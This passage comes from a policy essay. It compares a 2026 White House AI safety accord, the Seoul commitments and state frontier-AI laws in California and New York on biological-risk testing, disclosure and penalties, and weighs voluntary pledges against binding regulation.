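- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas that include biological and chemical threats;
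- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
- give an independent committee of its board the job of overseeing the process and making sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord improves on the Seoul commitments by giving an outsider a definite role, but that role is to assess whether the company's controls operate "as intended". An auditor could confirm that a biology filter works as designed without deciding whether it was designed to block enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method of testing. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the quoted text sets no risk threshold and includes no promise to withhold a dangerous model.

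The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to put minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date.

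At the signing of the accord, Trump said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and he named China as the main competitor. He then set up a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them, and Vance praised this approach at the signing, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Competitiveness may explain why the accord is voluntary, but the text does not give that reason, and the administration also had other reasons for disliking regulation.

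### What state law adds

California and New York passed the first state laws on frontier AI in 2025, and Illinois has followed. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | Who tests for biological risk | Who sees the result | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers' commitments | The scientists who build the software | Whoever they consider an appropriate audience | No stated penalty |
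| Seoul commitments | The company, with outside evaluators where appropriate | The public, apart from sensitive details; governments may see more | No stated penalty |
| White House accord | The company; its external auditor assesses the controls | The company's board committee | The committee makes sure the company fixes the problem; no legal penalty |
| California | The company, which must disclose how far outsiders took part | The public sees a summary; a state office receives reports of serious incidents | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
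| New York | The company | The public sees safety information; the state receives incident reports within 72 hours | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The California law enforces companies' own policies. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that its models help someone make biological weapons, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. A voluntary promise in the framework is therefore legally binding until the company changes it, which it may do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A policy that makes pausing depend on a competitive lead could be lawful, but the public would find out about it.

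SB 53 also does not cover most biological AI models. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, about 45 times the estimated amount used to train the larger version of Evo 2. The accord has a similar gap, because nonprofit and university laboratories that train models on virus genomes have not signed it.

The federal government has used competitiveness as an argument against such laws. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that called for American dominance in AI under a "minimally burdensome" national policy and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's requirements remained in force. The administration cites national competition as a reason to remove safety and disclosure rules along with other regulation, whereas the company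 policies are about commercial rivals.

### The case for pledges, and what they leave out

Pledges take effect faster than laws. The accord's signatories are due to have auditors about three months after signing, whereas New York's law takes effect more than a year after the governor signed it. The European Union took over five years to go from a first draft of the AI Act to enforceable duties for the most capable models. A company can also change a test within days if someone finds a new way to misuse a model, while a legislature would have to amend a law or leave the details to a regulator.

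The companies also have most of the relevant expertise. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shows how competitors can pool what they know about preventing biological misuse. The Forum drew on discussions with outside biosecurity specialists. Companies would probably share less if each disclosure could become evidence in a lawsuit.

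The case for confidentiality is stronger in biology than in most fields. The open letter on DNA screening published by the Foundation for American Innovation states that AI systems outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own specialities. A detailed record of those questions and answers could help an attacker. A company can show such material privately to a trusted evaluator and still publish the overall result, as with NIST's tests of DNA suppliers.

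Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the accord as a path to self-regulation and "in many ways a positive step", but argues that it leaves other governance questions open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Some supporters of pledges think they are not enough even in principle. Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, who is listed as a supporter of the protein designers' commitments, co-wrote *AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy paper whose first authors are Doni Bloomfield and Jaspreet Pannu. The paper describes developers' voluntary commitments as important but says they "cannot stand alone", and it calls for mandatory rules for the most dangerous biological models.

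The main weakness of a pledge is that a company can change it when keeping it hurts its business, which is when the public needs it most. Legislators can also weaken a law, as the EU's postponements show, but they have to do it in the open and usually for every company at once. A rule that applies to all domestic competitors also removes much of the reason for clauses like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, although companies would still face foreign competitors outside its reach.

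The accord leaves room for such a rule, since its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could start by requiring a public summary of each auditor's findings. Under the present text, an auditor who finds that a company's biological safeguards do not work reports to that company's board committee, and neither the auditor nor the committee has to tell anyone else.
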